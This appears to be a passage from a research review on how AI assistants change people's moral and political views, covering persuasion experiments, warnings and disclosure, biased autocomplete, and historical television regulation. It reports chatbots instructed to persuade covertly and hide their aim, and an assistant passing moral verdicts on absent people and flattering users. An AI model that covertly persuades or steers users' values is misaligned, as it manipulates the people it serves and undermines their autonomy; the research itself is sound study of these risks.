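When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Those averages come from only 26 people, because many had given no low ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The changes between the second and third ratings were too small to rule out chance, although the paper's abstract describes the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks.

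The main weakness is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way by themselves, an effect called regression to the mean. A participant who has just argued with his boss might give the manager an 8 today and a 7 in a fortnight, with no chatbot involved. The average for the harmless chats stayed flat, but it combined high and low ratings, so drifts towards the middle from both ends could have cancelled out.

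Teng and colleagues answered this by splitting the ratings from the harmless chats into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither set changed significantly within the session, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about did. This is fairly good evidence of an immediate effect.

The evidence at two weeks is weaker. By then the high ratings from the harmless chats had fallen significantly, as regression to the mean would predict. Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's influence lasted because the ratings it had lowered held steady, but they measured this from the end of the conversation rather than from the start. Suppose two acts both start at 7.5. The chatbot talks one down to 7.0, where it stays, while the other stays at 7.5 through a harmless chat and drifts to 7.0 afterwards. Those results would fit their argument, yet the chatbot would have made no difference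 by the end. Teng and colleagues also compared the whole change, from first rating to last. Ratings moved in the chatbot's direction by an average of about 16% of their starting value, while those from the harmless chats rose by 3%, a difference that only just reached significance. But this comparison again mixed high and low ratings from the harmless chats, and they don't report it for each group separately, so it can't rule out drift towards the middle.

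Lyu and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people to a chatbot at random, regardless of their starting scores. Teng and colleagues could have avoided it by arguing for a stricter view of half the high ratings.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot changed anyone's values. It was instructed to argue for leniency by raising motives, pressure and missing information. A participant who imagines that the manager had nobody else to promote may judge him less harshly but still disapprove of nepotism just as much. People's views on punishment moved much less than their ratings of immorality, and those the chatbot persuaded to give a more lenient rating didn't want significantly less punishment.

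### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often this kind of influence occurs outside studies. The best evidence on that comes from the conversations with Claude that Sharma and colleagues rated, all from one week in December 2025. They define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than passing preferences, and call a value judgement distorted when it no longer fits the person's own values. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone thinking of quitting a job. She cares most about creative work, but after talking to Claude she starts to weigh titles and pay instead.

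A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers measured something easier to see, which was how far users handed their moral judgements over to Claude. They rated each conversation on four levels:

- None: Claude helps the user clarify their own values.
- Mild: the user sometimes asks what Claude thinks is right but keeps the final say.
- Moderate: the user regularly treats Claude as the judge, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
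- Severe: the user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude, and might say they trust nobody else's.

One Claude model screened out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as those about code, and a stronger one rated the rest. Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement.

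About 1 in 70 conversations had mild potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, 1 in 210 had moderate potential and 1 in 2,100 had severe potential, or roughly 2% altogether. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers use for illustration, about 48,000 a day would have severe potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential.

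Typically, a user asked whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude judged someone who wasn't there to reply. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what the user deserved. Users nearly always asked for these judgements and rarely disputed them.

The researchers found no conversation in this sample in which Claude had demonstrably distorted a value judgement, but they could detect distortion only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation. A person who has adopted Claude's idea of a good husband has no reason to complain. Many people who ask for a verdict will also get one that fits their values. The researchers therefore can't tell from the records how often Claude influences users' values, only how often users give it an opening to do so.

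Such openings may be growing more common. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't be the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues don't know the cause. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

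### Personalization and repeated advice

If people do confide in assistants more, it matters whether an assistant that remembers them gains more influence over time. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and the third had neither.

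Personalization made little difference. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over the week and found it more competent and more useful. At first, people with either personalized version were less willing to take its advice than people with the standard version, by about 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations, perhaps because the personalization seemed presumptuous. Willingness then rose in every group. People whose chatbot had a memory began revealing more about themselves with each session, but they didn't report more intimate conversations than the other groups did.

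By the end, participants in general thought it more acceptable to turn to chatbots for advice, care and friendship, and to tell them intimate things. This change in social norms could speed up other changes if people then take more moral questions to an assistant. But everyone in the study used a chatbot. Without a group that spent the week talking to friends or writing a diary, Akbulut and colleagues can't tell how much of the change came from the AI rather than from thinking about relationships every day.

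The researchers focused on advice, trust and disclosure rather than moral views. For those outcomes, their results weaken the case for slowing assistants down by keeping memory off, at least over the first week. The study lasted five days, so it can't show what an assistant could do with everything a person had confided in it over three years.

People also seem to weigh the reasons an assistant gives. Akbulut and colleagues cite *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it came with poor justifications. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighing reasons would not protect people from bad advice that is well argued.

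### Whether people become more alike

If hundreds of millions of people take moral advice from a few similar models, their values might converge. So far, researchers have better evidence of convergence in what people write than in what they believe. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these stories better on average than stories written without help, but the stories were also more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha found that a model's suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans.

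People can write similar essays without thinking alike. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He compared argumentative essays people wrote alone or with one of two models. Essays written with the model trained on human feedback were more alike, but mainly because of the text the model supplied. The parts people wrote themselves were no less varied. But readers see the whole essay, so public argument could become more uniform even if writers' views didn't. Other experiments have found that biased writing suggestions can also shift writers' views.

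Lyu and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on whether chatbots make people's moral views more alike. Everyone in a group talked to a chatbot with the same moral theory, so their scores might have moved closer together. In the group with the rule-based chatbot, the standard deviation of scores on rules was 0.87 before the discussions, 0.84 straight after and 0.94 two weeks later. In the group with the outcome-based chatbot, the standard deviation of scores on outcomes rose from 0.78 to 0.95 and then 1.05. Each chatbot moved its group's average a long way, but the members still differed from one another about as much as before, or more. Errors in the scores could be hiding some convergence, and the researchers didn't design the study to look for it.

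Convergence is more likely if an assistant adapts its argument to each person, as Teng and colleagues' chatbot did when it argued for leniency with strict people and for strictness with lenient ones. An assistant trained to supply whichever side the user has overlooked might also bring users' views closer together, even if it favoured neither side overall. Nobody has yet tested this on moral questions over a long period.

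### How little is known about ordinary use over years

Together, the experiments suggest that assistants can change people's moral judgements substantially in one sitting when their developers instruct them to. Lyu and colleagues found that more than half of the difference remained two weeks later, but how much would remain after a year is unknown. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, only about 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, and effects on moral judgement might fade as much.

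Ordinary users also get much less exposure. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 520 a year. At the rates in Sharma and colleagues' data, about ten of those would involve handing over some moral judgement, and fewer than three would reach the moderate or severe level. Lyu and colleagues' participants therefore went through about two years' worth of such conversations in one session. The comparison is crude because the count leaves out conversations in which Claude discussed a moral question but left the judgement to the user, and because a small number of people probably account for much of the total. Those people might change quickly while the average user hardly changes.

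A study lasting several years would face problems that these short ones largely avoided. Researchers can't easily find a comparison group, because people who agree to give up assistants will still read emails, news and sermons that others wrote with one. If researchers compare heavy and light users instead, they can't tell whether assistants changed the heavy users or people whose values were already changing went looking for advice. People also drop out, and Lyu and colleagues lost 34 of their 160 recruits in three weeks.

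The assistants also change. Lyu and colleagues registered their plans in October 2024 and published in April 2026, by which time OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A ten-year study would cover dozens of models, any of which could change people's values. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations to look for a trend.

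Developers could avoid some of these problems by randomly varying one feature among users who agreed to take part. Half might get an assistant that gives moral verdicts when asked, and the other half one that asks them questions first. Researchers would then survey both groups about their values every few months. The developer would have to maintain that difference for years while replacing the underlying models, even if customers clearly preferred one version.

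## Whether people can notice the influence and resist it

People can control an assistant's influence on them only if they notice it, because otherwise they have no reason to switch off its memory or ask for the other side. In the experiments on political persuasion, people barely noticed covert arguments and were poor at spotting false claims. Warning people in advance might help. In tests from 2026, a few sentences of warning roughly halved how far a chatbot moved people's opinions, but a warning to people writing essays with an AI made no difference.

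### A warning before the argument

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants answered questions about their views on a political subject, had at least three exchanges with a language model that was trying to change those views, and then answered the same questions again. Just before the conversation, some of them read a short warning that language models sound confident but aren't always accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to "persuade or manipulate", and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

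In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. A 100-point score combined their answers to four opinion questions with their choice of which of two housing charities should receive a $100 donation. The warning reduced the change in this score by 1.8 points. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 contested subjects, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Also telling people which side the model would take made almost no difference, with a reduction of 3.5 points.

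Pooling both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut opinion change by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 60%. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, too little to distinguish from zero. The warnings seem to have made people warier of the conversation without making them warier of AI in general.

The 48% figure is an average of percentage reductions across topics and types of appeal. In points, the warning reduced persuasion by about 2 on average, while people who got no warning moved by an average of 8.4, which suggests a reduction closer to a quarter. The two averages weight the topics differently, so their ratio isn't a better estimate, but "about half" is less certain than it looks. Some of the 8.4 points may also be regression to the mean, because the model argued against anyone who started with a clear view. Regression would affect warned and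 unwarned people equally, so the warning may have removed a larger share of the real persuasion than these figures suggest.

Participants read the warning right before a conversation about one political question, and the researchers measured their views right afterwards. The experiments can't show whether people would remember the warning a month later, or still pay attention to it after seeing it fifty times. Some people may also have reported less change because the warning implied that a sensible person wouldn't be swayed.

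### Disclosing the AI and disclosing its purpose

Governments have mostly required a simpler notice that people are dealing with an AI. The EU AI Act has required this of chatbot providers since 2 August 2026. In the week before the requirement took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a notice on 1,500 British adults. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the policy on a 100-point scale, and people who saw a prominent AI label moved 13.1. The label added little to what people already knew, since at least 98% of every group realised that they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30% remembered seeing one.

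A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. They moved only 6.3 points. They also rated the chatbot as more manipulative and said they had argued with it more in their heads. They didn't cut the conversation short, so they heard as many arguments but were less persuaded. The experiment can't separate the effects of revealing the aim, the method and the secrecy. Orchinik and Rand's results suggest that people don't need to know which side the AI is on to resist it, as long as they know it may be taking one.

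AI labels don't help people resist written messages either. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed each of 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy. The messages raised support by almost 10 points on average. It made no significant difference whether participants thought an AI or a human expert had written them, although nearly everyone believed the AI label.

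Disclosure rules can slow changes in opinion, but only if they require the right information. Requiring a campaign to reveal its chatbot's purpose might halve the effect of each conversation, whereas the notice that European law now requires, which tells people they are talking to an AI, appears to make almost no difference.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Warnings were much less effective in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). Across its two experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays on debatable subjects (Dolan 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

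In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. People who got the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Velez and colleagues' overt conversation moved views about as far on a different subject, a basic income. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so the arguments alone can't explain the shift. Even the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion moved towards the AI's position.

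In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. People who wrote with the AI again moved towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote without it didn't change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither group shifted any less.

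Most people didn't notice the influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), students who wrote with a gender-biased assistant portrayed women as less assertive and less self-directed, while their essays about men didn't change. The paper gives figures for two groups, and none of the 83 students in them reported noticing anything unusual.

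### Why a warning might work in a chat but not in an essay

The two warning studies differed in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

| | Arguing with a chatbot | Writing with autocomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Orchinik and Rand | Williams-Ceci and colleagues |
| Task | Discuss a political question with an AI that takes a side | Write an essay while an AI suggests phrases |
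| Warning | AI can be prompted to persuade, and may present one side | AI may be biased or spread misinformation (press reports differ) |
| Timing | Just before the chat | Before writing, or just after |
| What people probably thought they were doing | Hearing someone else's case | Making their own |
| Effect of the warning | Opinion change fell by about half | No reduction |

The wording of the warnings may explain part of the gap. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the researchers warned participants about possible misinformation, but also quotes Naaman as saying they told people the AI was biased. Science News compares the warning to ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. A writer watching for mistakes might confirm that the Constitution bans cruel punishment and still accept a one-sided case against the death penalty. Orchinik and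 Rand warned people to expect selective arguments. Researchers could easily test whether the wording matters by giving that exact warning to people who write with autocomplete.

Timing is a less likely explanation, because people were warned beforehand in both studies. Williams-Ceci wonders whether writers need to see the warning alongside the suggestions. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tried something close to that in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political issues and could then edit an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Readers thought the AI versions made the writers sound more confident and more extreme. Most writers said they wouldn't want to seem more extreme, but they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63%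 of the time.

The researchers then studied another 669 writers and showed some of them a pop-up about these distortions, before they edited and again before they chose a version. The pop-up changed neither how often people edited the AI's text nor how often they preferred it. This counts against the idea that writers only need a reminder at the right moment. However, the researchers measured which text people accepted, not whether their opinions changed.

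The most plausible explanation is that writing something makes it feel like your own view. Williams-Ceci suggests that people might adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or find that the AI's arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. She says the experiments weren't designed to tell these apart.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the writing process in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions with an opinionated autocomplete, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. The suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writers had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then judged the AI's idea and built on it instead of looking for one of their own. They still felt in full control because they could edit every word. A warning in a chat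 gives people an opponent to resist, but writers who think they are making their own case may not see one. That would explain why the warnings failed, but no one has tested it.

Presenting an AI assistant as having particular values may help people resist its influence. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that writers relied less on an assistant presented this way. But relying on it less doesn't guarantee that a writer's opinions won't change. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiment, opinions shifted even among people who rejected every suggestion.

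### Arguing back

People seem to resist a chatbot's influence better when they argue back, but they argue less when they know they are talking to a chatbot. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI used fewer words such as "but" and "however", defended their position less, and changed their minds more.

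In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many described its position as fixed in advance. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and don't bother trying if they think they can't. To test this, he and his colleague told participants that the AI could be persuaded. Those participants argued more, and the AI's advantage over the supposed human shrank. It also shrank when participants had the goal of persuading their partner, and disappeared when they got a message they couldn't answer. His explanation is therefore better tested than any of those for the autocomplete result.

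It may not apply everywhere, though. People have little at stake in when they exercise, and PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI. Arguing back also has a drawback, which Tomaino points out: people who argue come up with new reasons for what they already think. Someone who is wrong about vaccines and argues with an assistant for an hour may end up more certain, so making people harder to persuade does not necessarily make them better at deliberation.

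### A quarter of an hour of training

The effects of teaching people how assistants work might last longer than those of a warning. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, copy example answers, and choose whichever of two replies a reward model would score higher. They also learn how a model picks up stereotypes and how it can use emotional appeals. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

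The 274 participants then each talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money out of them by any means, and the third recommended hotels while promoting certain ones. The tutorial cut the odds of going along with the chatbot by 42%. For example, if half of the people without the tutorial had gone along, about 37% of those with it would have. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 4% to 65%. No real money changed hands, and the researchers measured purchases and donations rather than political or moral views.

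Trained people were less likely than untrained people to give to either the swindler or the charity. Among those who gave, trained people gave more to the charity and less to the swindler, which may reflect better judgement, but these groups were small. The tutorial raised people's scores on a test of AI literacy, but the scores didn't predict who resisted, so Fan and colleagues don't know why it worked. They also didn't check whether it still worked a week later, and a school that wanted to teach this would need to know both.

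### Who would have to provide the protection

A disclosure of a chatbot's purpose has to come from whoever runs it, because nobody else knows its instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which already make advertisers name their sponsors. They want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit, since a campaign could lie about its aims. Disclosure would hurt honest campaigns, because participants who saw the instructions thought less of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it. A dishonest campaign running an open-weight model on its own server would probably disclose nothing.

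An election authority, a school or an app store could issue a general warning without knowing any assistant's instructions, so the warning doesn't depend on the persuader's honesty. Orchinik and Rand found general warnings about as effective as specific ones. A general warning would also reach people who never open a settings menu, so it could do far more than an optional setting to slow the overall change in how people form values.

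A warning can help only if people keep reading it. Even with Velez and colleagues' covertly persuasive chatbot, a warning on every conversation would have been irrelevant about 29 times out of 30. Users might learn to ignore it, or start to doubt good advice about their health. A developer could show the warning only when a conversation turned to politics or morals, but American courts would probably treat a law requiring that as a content-based regulation of speech. Judges might also be less willing to accept "this AI may manipulate you" as a plain fact than "this is an AI".

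For writing tools, changing the default settings looks more promising than adding another warning. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so he knows the original idea is his. Google and Microsoft could build that habit into their word processors by holding back suggestions until the user has written a draft or asks for help. Bhat and colleagues' findings suggest that this would give people time to form a view, but none of these experiments tested it. It might also have little effect on what people publish, since most of the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study preferred the AI's paragraphs to the ones they had already written themselves.

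Developers could also make the suggestions less distorting. Röttger and colleagues found that instructing a model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly help. Reward models trained on readers' ratings reduced the distortions that writers objected to, but people were less willing to accept the AI's text. Competition therefore discourages developers from using this remedy, much as it discourages them from training out flattery.

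## What happened when governments set the pace of television

Governments have controlled the spread of a persuasive medium before. A television station needed a frequency, and governments decided who could use one. The United States held television back for three and a half years, Canada sped it up, and South Africa kept it out until 1976. Researchers have compared places that got television early with places that got it late. Such comparisons are harder with AI assistants, which reached most countries almost at once.

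### The American licence freeze

On 30 September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, stopped acting on applications for new television stations. Its reasons were technical. It had placed stations in neighbouring markets too close together, and their signals interfered. The FCC's *Sixth Report and Order* (1952) explained that hearings had raised serious doubts about the commission's national table of channels, and that every new licence would have made the table harder to redraw.

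The FCC expected the freeze to last a few months, but the hearings grew to cover colour television and a new band of frequencies. Time magazine's *TV Thaw*, published the week the freeze ended in April 1952, reported 108 stations and said half the nation was still without television. The new table of channel assignments had room for 2,053 stations in 1,291 communities, and the FCC reserved 242 of them for noncommercial educational use. It argued that commercial applicants would otherwise take the channels before schools and small towns could afford to use them. The delay therefore gave the FCC a chance to decide both when the country would get television and what kind it would be.

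The FCC's freeze on new television licences divided the country in a way that was useful to researchers, though nobody at the FCC was trying to protect voters from television. Stations that already had licences kept broadcasting, while cities where applications came too late had to wait. Of nearly 3,000 American counties with good records, about 1,100 were in range of a station before 1952, and about 1,800 came into range that year or later.

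### Television and turnout in the United States

In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), the economist Matthew Gentzkow used this division to study voting. The largest and richest cities got television first, so comparing them with everywhere else would have been misleading. But a station's signal carried roughly 100 miles, far enough to reach rural places such as Newton County, Indiana, which had no urban population but was in Chicago's television market. Gentzkow could therefore compare rural counties that happened to be near an early station with similar ones that weren't, and check whether turnout began to fall when television arrived.

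Gentzkow found that each year of television lowered turnout by about 0.2 percentage points in midterm elections. The estimate for presidential elections was 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero. By 1970, on his preferred estimate, television had cut midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 points, half of the fall since the 1950s. In presidential elections it had cut turnout by 3.1 points, about a quarter of the fall. Under other reasonable assumptions, the midterm figure ranged from 4.1 to 9.5 points, and he advised "a great deal of caution" about the size of the effect.

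He attributes this to people giving up better sources of political news. In 1952, people in counties with television were 11 to 12 points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and about 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Television didn't make up for the loss. The evening news on NBC and CBS lasted 15 minutes until 1963, and local stations usually gave 20 minutes of their half-hour of news to sport and weather. Before the election, people with television were also 25 points less likely to be able to name a House candidate they planned to vote for.

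The harm could also reach people who never bought a television, because television competed with newspapers for readers and advertisers. *Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2020) presents a model in which national television news can lead newspapers to supply less local news. Newspaper readers without a television would then get less local news because other people were watching.

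The freeze seems to have delayed the fall in turnout but not reduced it. By Gentzkow's estimate of 0.196 points per year, a county that got television four years later than a similar one would have had midterm turnout about 0.8 points higher. Turnout in counties with early television fell relative to turnout in the others until 1952. After that the gap stayed about the same, as one would expect if turnout in the late counties had begun to fall at the same rate. Gentzkow couldn't rule out other patterns, such as an effect that weakened over time.

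### Norway's slower, public television

When Norway's parliament debated television, opponents warned of "American conditions". The country chose a state service modelled on the BBC. The service began in 1960 and took more than two decades to reach everyone because of the mountains and the many small, isolated communities. Whether a village got a signal early often depended on which side of a mountain it was on.

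Sørensen (2016), in *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout*, compared Norwegian municipalities before and after state television reached them and found a modest rise in turnout. Surveys of the same people around three successive elections showed that television also increased interest in politics. In BI Norwegian Business School's *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (2017), he added that television replaced radio as a source of political news but did not reduce newspaper subscriptions. Turnout rose about as much in local elections as in national ones, which surprised him because television covered little local politics.

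Norway and the United States differed in both the speed of the rollout and the kind of television, so comparing them can't show which mattered. A later change in Norway helps separate the two. The government opened broadcasting to competition in 1981, and commercial cable television then spread gradually from place to place. *The Impact of Commercial Television on Turnout and Public Policy* (Ellingsen and Hernæs, 2018) found that cable lowered turnout in municipal elections and reduced how much political information people came across, especially people with less schooling, who watched more commercial television. Gradual expansion had not prevented the harm, but cable reached people who already had television, so its effect may differ from that of a first channel.

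### Canada's one-station policy

Canada's government wanted television to spread quickly. It worried that Canadians would come to depend on American programmes, and that companies would build several stations in Toronto and none in smaller places. From 1952 to 1958 it therefore allowed only one station in each area. Some areas got a public station run by the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), and others got a private one. Within two years, three-quarters of the population lived in range of a signal.

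The policy also created an unusually good experiment, because viewers couldn't choose whether they got a public or private station. Every station carried CBC programmes, but private stations added more local news, which was cheap to make and popular. In prime time, private stations showed 40 minutes of locally produced information for every hour of national information, compared with 18 minutes on public stations. The first seven private licences went to owners of local newspapers and radio stations, who presumably already employed reporters.

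*From Couch to Poll* (Bühler and Dickens, 2024) studied turnout in 263 electoral districts. Districts near Toronto and Montreal were always likely to get television early, so the researchers simulated 500 other orders in which the transmitters could have opened. They checked whether turnout fell in districts whose signal was stronger than the simulations predicted. Television lowered turnout by 2 to 3 percentage points overall, but the drop occurred only in districts with public television. Newspaper circulation fell at similar rates in both kinds of district, and the stations showed similar amounts of entertainment, so neither can easily explain the difference. Local news is the most likely explanation.

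Members of parliament seem to have noticed the difference too. Members from districts with public television talked less about their own areas and voted with their party more often, according to *National Content, Local Consequences*, 190researchblog's summary of the version of the study published in 2026. In the published version, public television also helped sitting politicians keep their seats. The 2024 draft showed no such advantage, so that result may depend on how the researchers analysed the data.

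| Case | How television spread | What it offered | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States from the 1940s | Quickly once a station opened, often reaching 70% of homes in about five years | Commercial television with little local politics | Fell |
| Norway from 1960 | Over more than two decades | Public television, while newspapers kept their subscribers | Rose slightly |
| Norway after 1981 | Gradually, by cable | Commercial television | Fell in municipal elections |
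| Canada, public stations | In range of most people within two years | Mostly national news | Fell by 2 to 3 points |
| Canada, private stations | Equally fast | National news and more local news | No detectable change |

### Whether the institution mattered more than the speed

These cases suggest that what television offered mattered more than how fast it arrived. Canada's public and private stations spread in the same few years, and only the public ones reduced turnout. In Norway, two gradual expansions had opposite effects.

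Turnout rose under public television in Norway but fell under it in Canada, so public ownership wasn't what protected turnout. Perhaps people keep voting as long as they can still learn about the candidates in their own area. Norwegians still had their newspapers, and Canadians with a private station had its local news. This explanation fits all five cases, but it came after the results were known, and no study has tested it across countries.

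Speed still affected the size of the effect. In the United States, television reduced turnout most in the counties where Gentzkow expected people to buy sets fastest. Where predicted ownership was one standard deviation above average, the yearly loss was more than twice as large. A slower rollout of the same programmes would probably have reduced turnout less in any given year, but television would still have lowered it.

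Turnout is also an imperfect guide to values, because someone who stops voting may care about the same things as before. In Canada, neither kind of station changed the vote shares of the two main parties. The evidence from India is more direct. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster reported in 2009 that after cable television reached villages there, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons. Commercial television had arrived quickly in those villages, and many people would call the result moral progress.

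### Why South Africa kept television out

South Africa's government refused to allow television for more than twenty years. In 1953 it turned down a proposal from the Rank Organisation, a British film company. It most often cited the cost of a national service, which would certainly have been high, but ministers also gave moral reasons. Hendrik Verwoerd, the prime minister from 1958 to 1966, compared television to atomic bombs and poison gas, arguing that being modern didn't make something desirable. Albert Hertzog, the minister responsible for broadcasting, called it a miniature cinema in the home that parents couldn't control.

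The political reasons had more to do with apartheid, the system of racial segregation that the ruling National Party enforced. The party relied on Afrikaners, and it feared that television would favour English over Afrikaans and take advertising from Afrikaans newspapers. Hertzog warned that imported films would show race mixing and that advertisements would make Black South Africans dissatisfied with their lot. He wanted to stop people from seeing other ways to live. Yet the government was willing to use television to influence foreigners, and it sent more than 200 of its own films to stations abroad between 1958 and 1963.

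The government's position became harder to defend as other countries adopted television. Neighbouring Rhodesia had it from 1960, and in 1969 white South Africans were embarrassed that they couldn't watch the moon landing live. By then a new prime minister, John Vorster, had removed Hertzog from his post. In 1971 a commission recommended introducing television under "effective control". It argued that satellites would eventually bring in foreign broadcasts anyway, and that censors couldn't check every video cassette. By introducing television itself, the government could at least make sure that it controlled the first channel.

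South Africa's national television service opened on 5 January 1976 with one channel, in English and Afrikaans, and it favoured the government. Channels in African languages followed at the end of 1981. The delay in introducing television had given the government time to build a broadcaster that it controlled, but whether the delay had slowed any change in values is much less clear. The whole country got the service at once, so researchers have no early and late areas to compare. The epidemiologist Brandon Centerwall instead compared countries, and found that between 1945 and 1974 the homicide rate among white people roughly doubled in the United States and fell slightly in South Africa. The two countries differed in too many other ways for television to be a safe explanation.

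Papua New Guinea tried a much shorter delay. In 1986 its parliament passed a law to keep television off the air until early 1988, while the government worked out a policy. A broadcaster that already had permission to start challenged the law, and in 1987 the Supreme Court struck it down for restricting freedom of expression. Television began that year. South Africa's government could delay television for decades partly because most of its people couldn't vote and no court could overturn a law for restricting expression. A democracy with strong courts may find it difficult to impose even a one-year delay.

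### Limits on viewing hours

Some governments allowed television but limited when people could watch it. Until 1957, British stations had to stop broadcasting between six and seven in the evening so parents could put small children to bed. The government also capped total broadcasting hours until 1972. Iceland's state broadcaster showed nothing on Thursdays until 1987.

Such limits reduce exposure regardless of the opinions programmes express, so they are among the closest precedents for a content-neutral rule on pace. Companies that lose revenue under such a rule are likely to object. Britain's commercial channel lost an hour of advertising every evening to the early-evening gap and pressed for it to end. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these limits changed what viewers believed.

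### The American fairness doctrine

Once most homes had a television, governments paid more attention to what was on it. From 1949 the FCC's fairness doctrine required American radio and television stations to spend a reasonable amount of time on controversial public issues and to give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard. Stations didn't have to give each side equal time, and they could present the other side in a different programme.

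The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). In 1964, a Pennsylvania radio station had broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on the journalist Fred Cook. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ruled in his favour. The Court reasoned that because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, the government could require those it licensed to share their airtime with others. The justices added that they might reconsider if the doctrine reduced coverage of public issues.

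That argument depended on scarcity. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right to reply in newspapers, even though many towns had only one paper. Anyone could legally start another, even if it was unlikely to succeed.

By 1985 the FCC believed the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from discussing controversy, because a station that avoided a subject was unlikely to face a complaint about balance. It also thought cable and new stations had made scarcity a weak reason for the rule. Congress voted to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine in August 1987.

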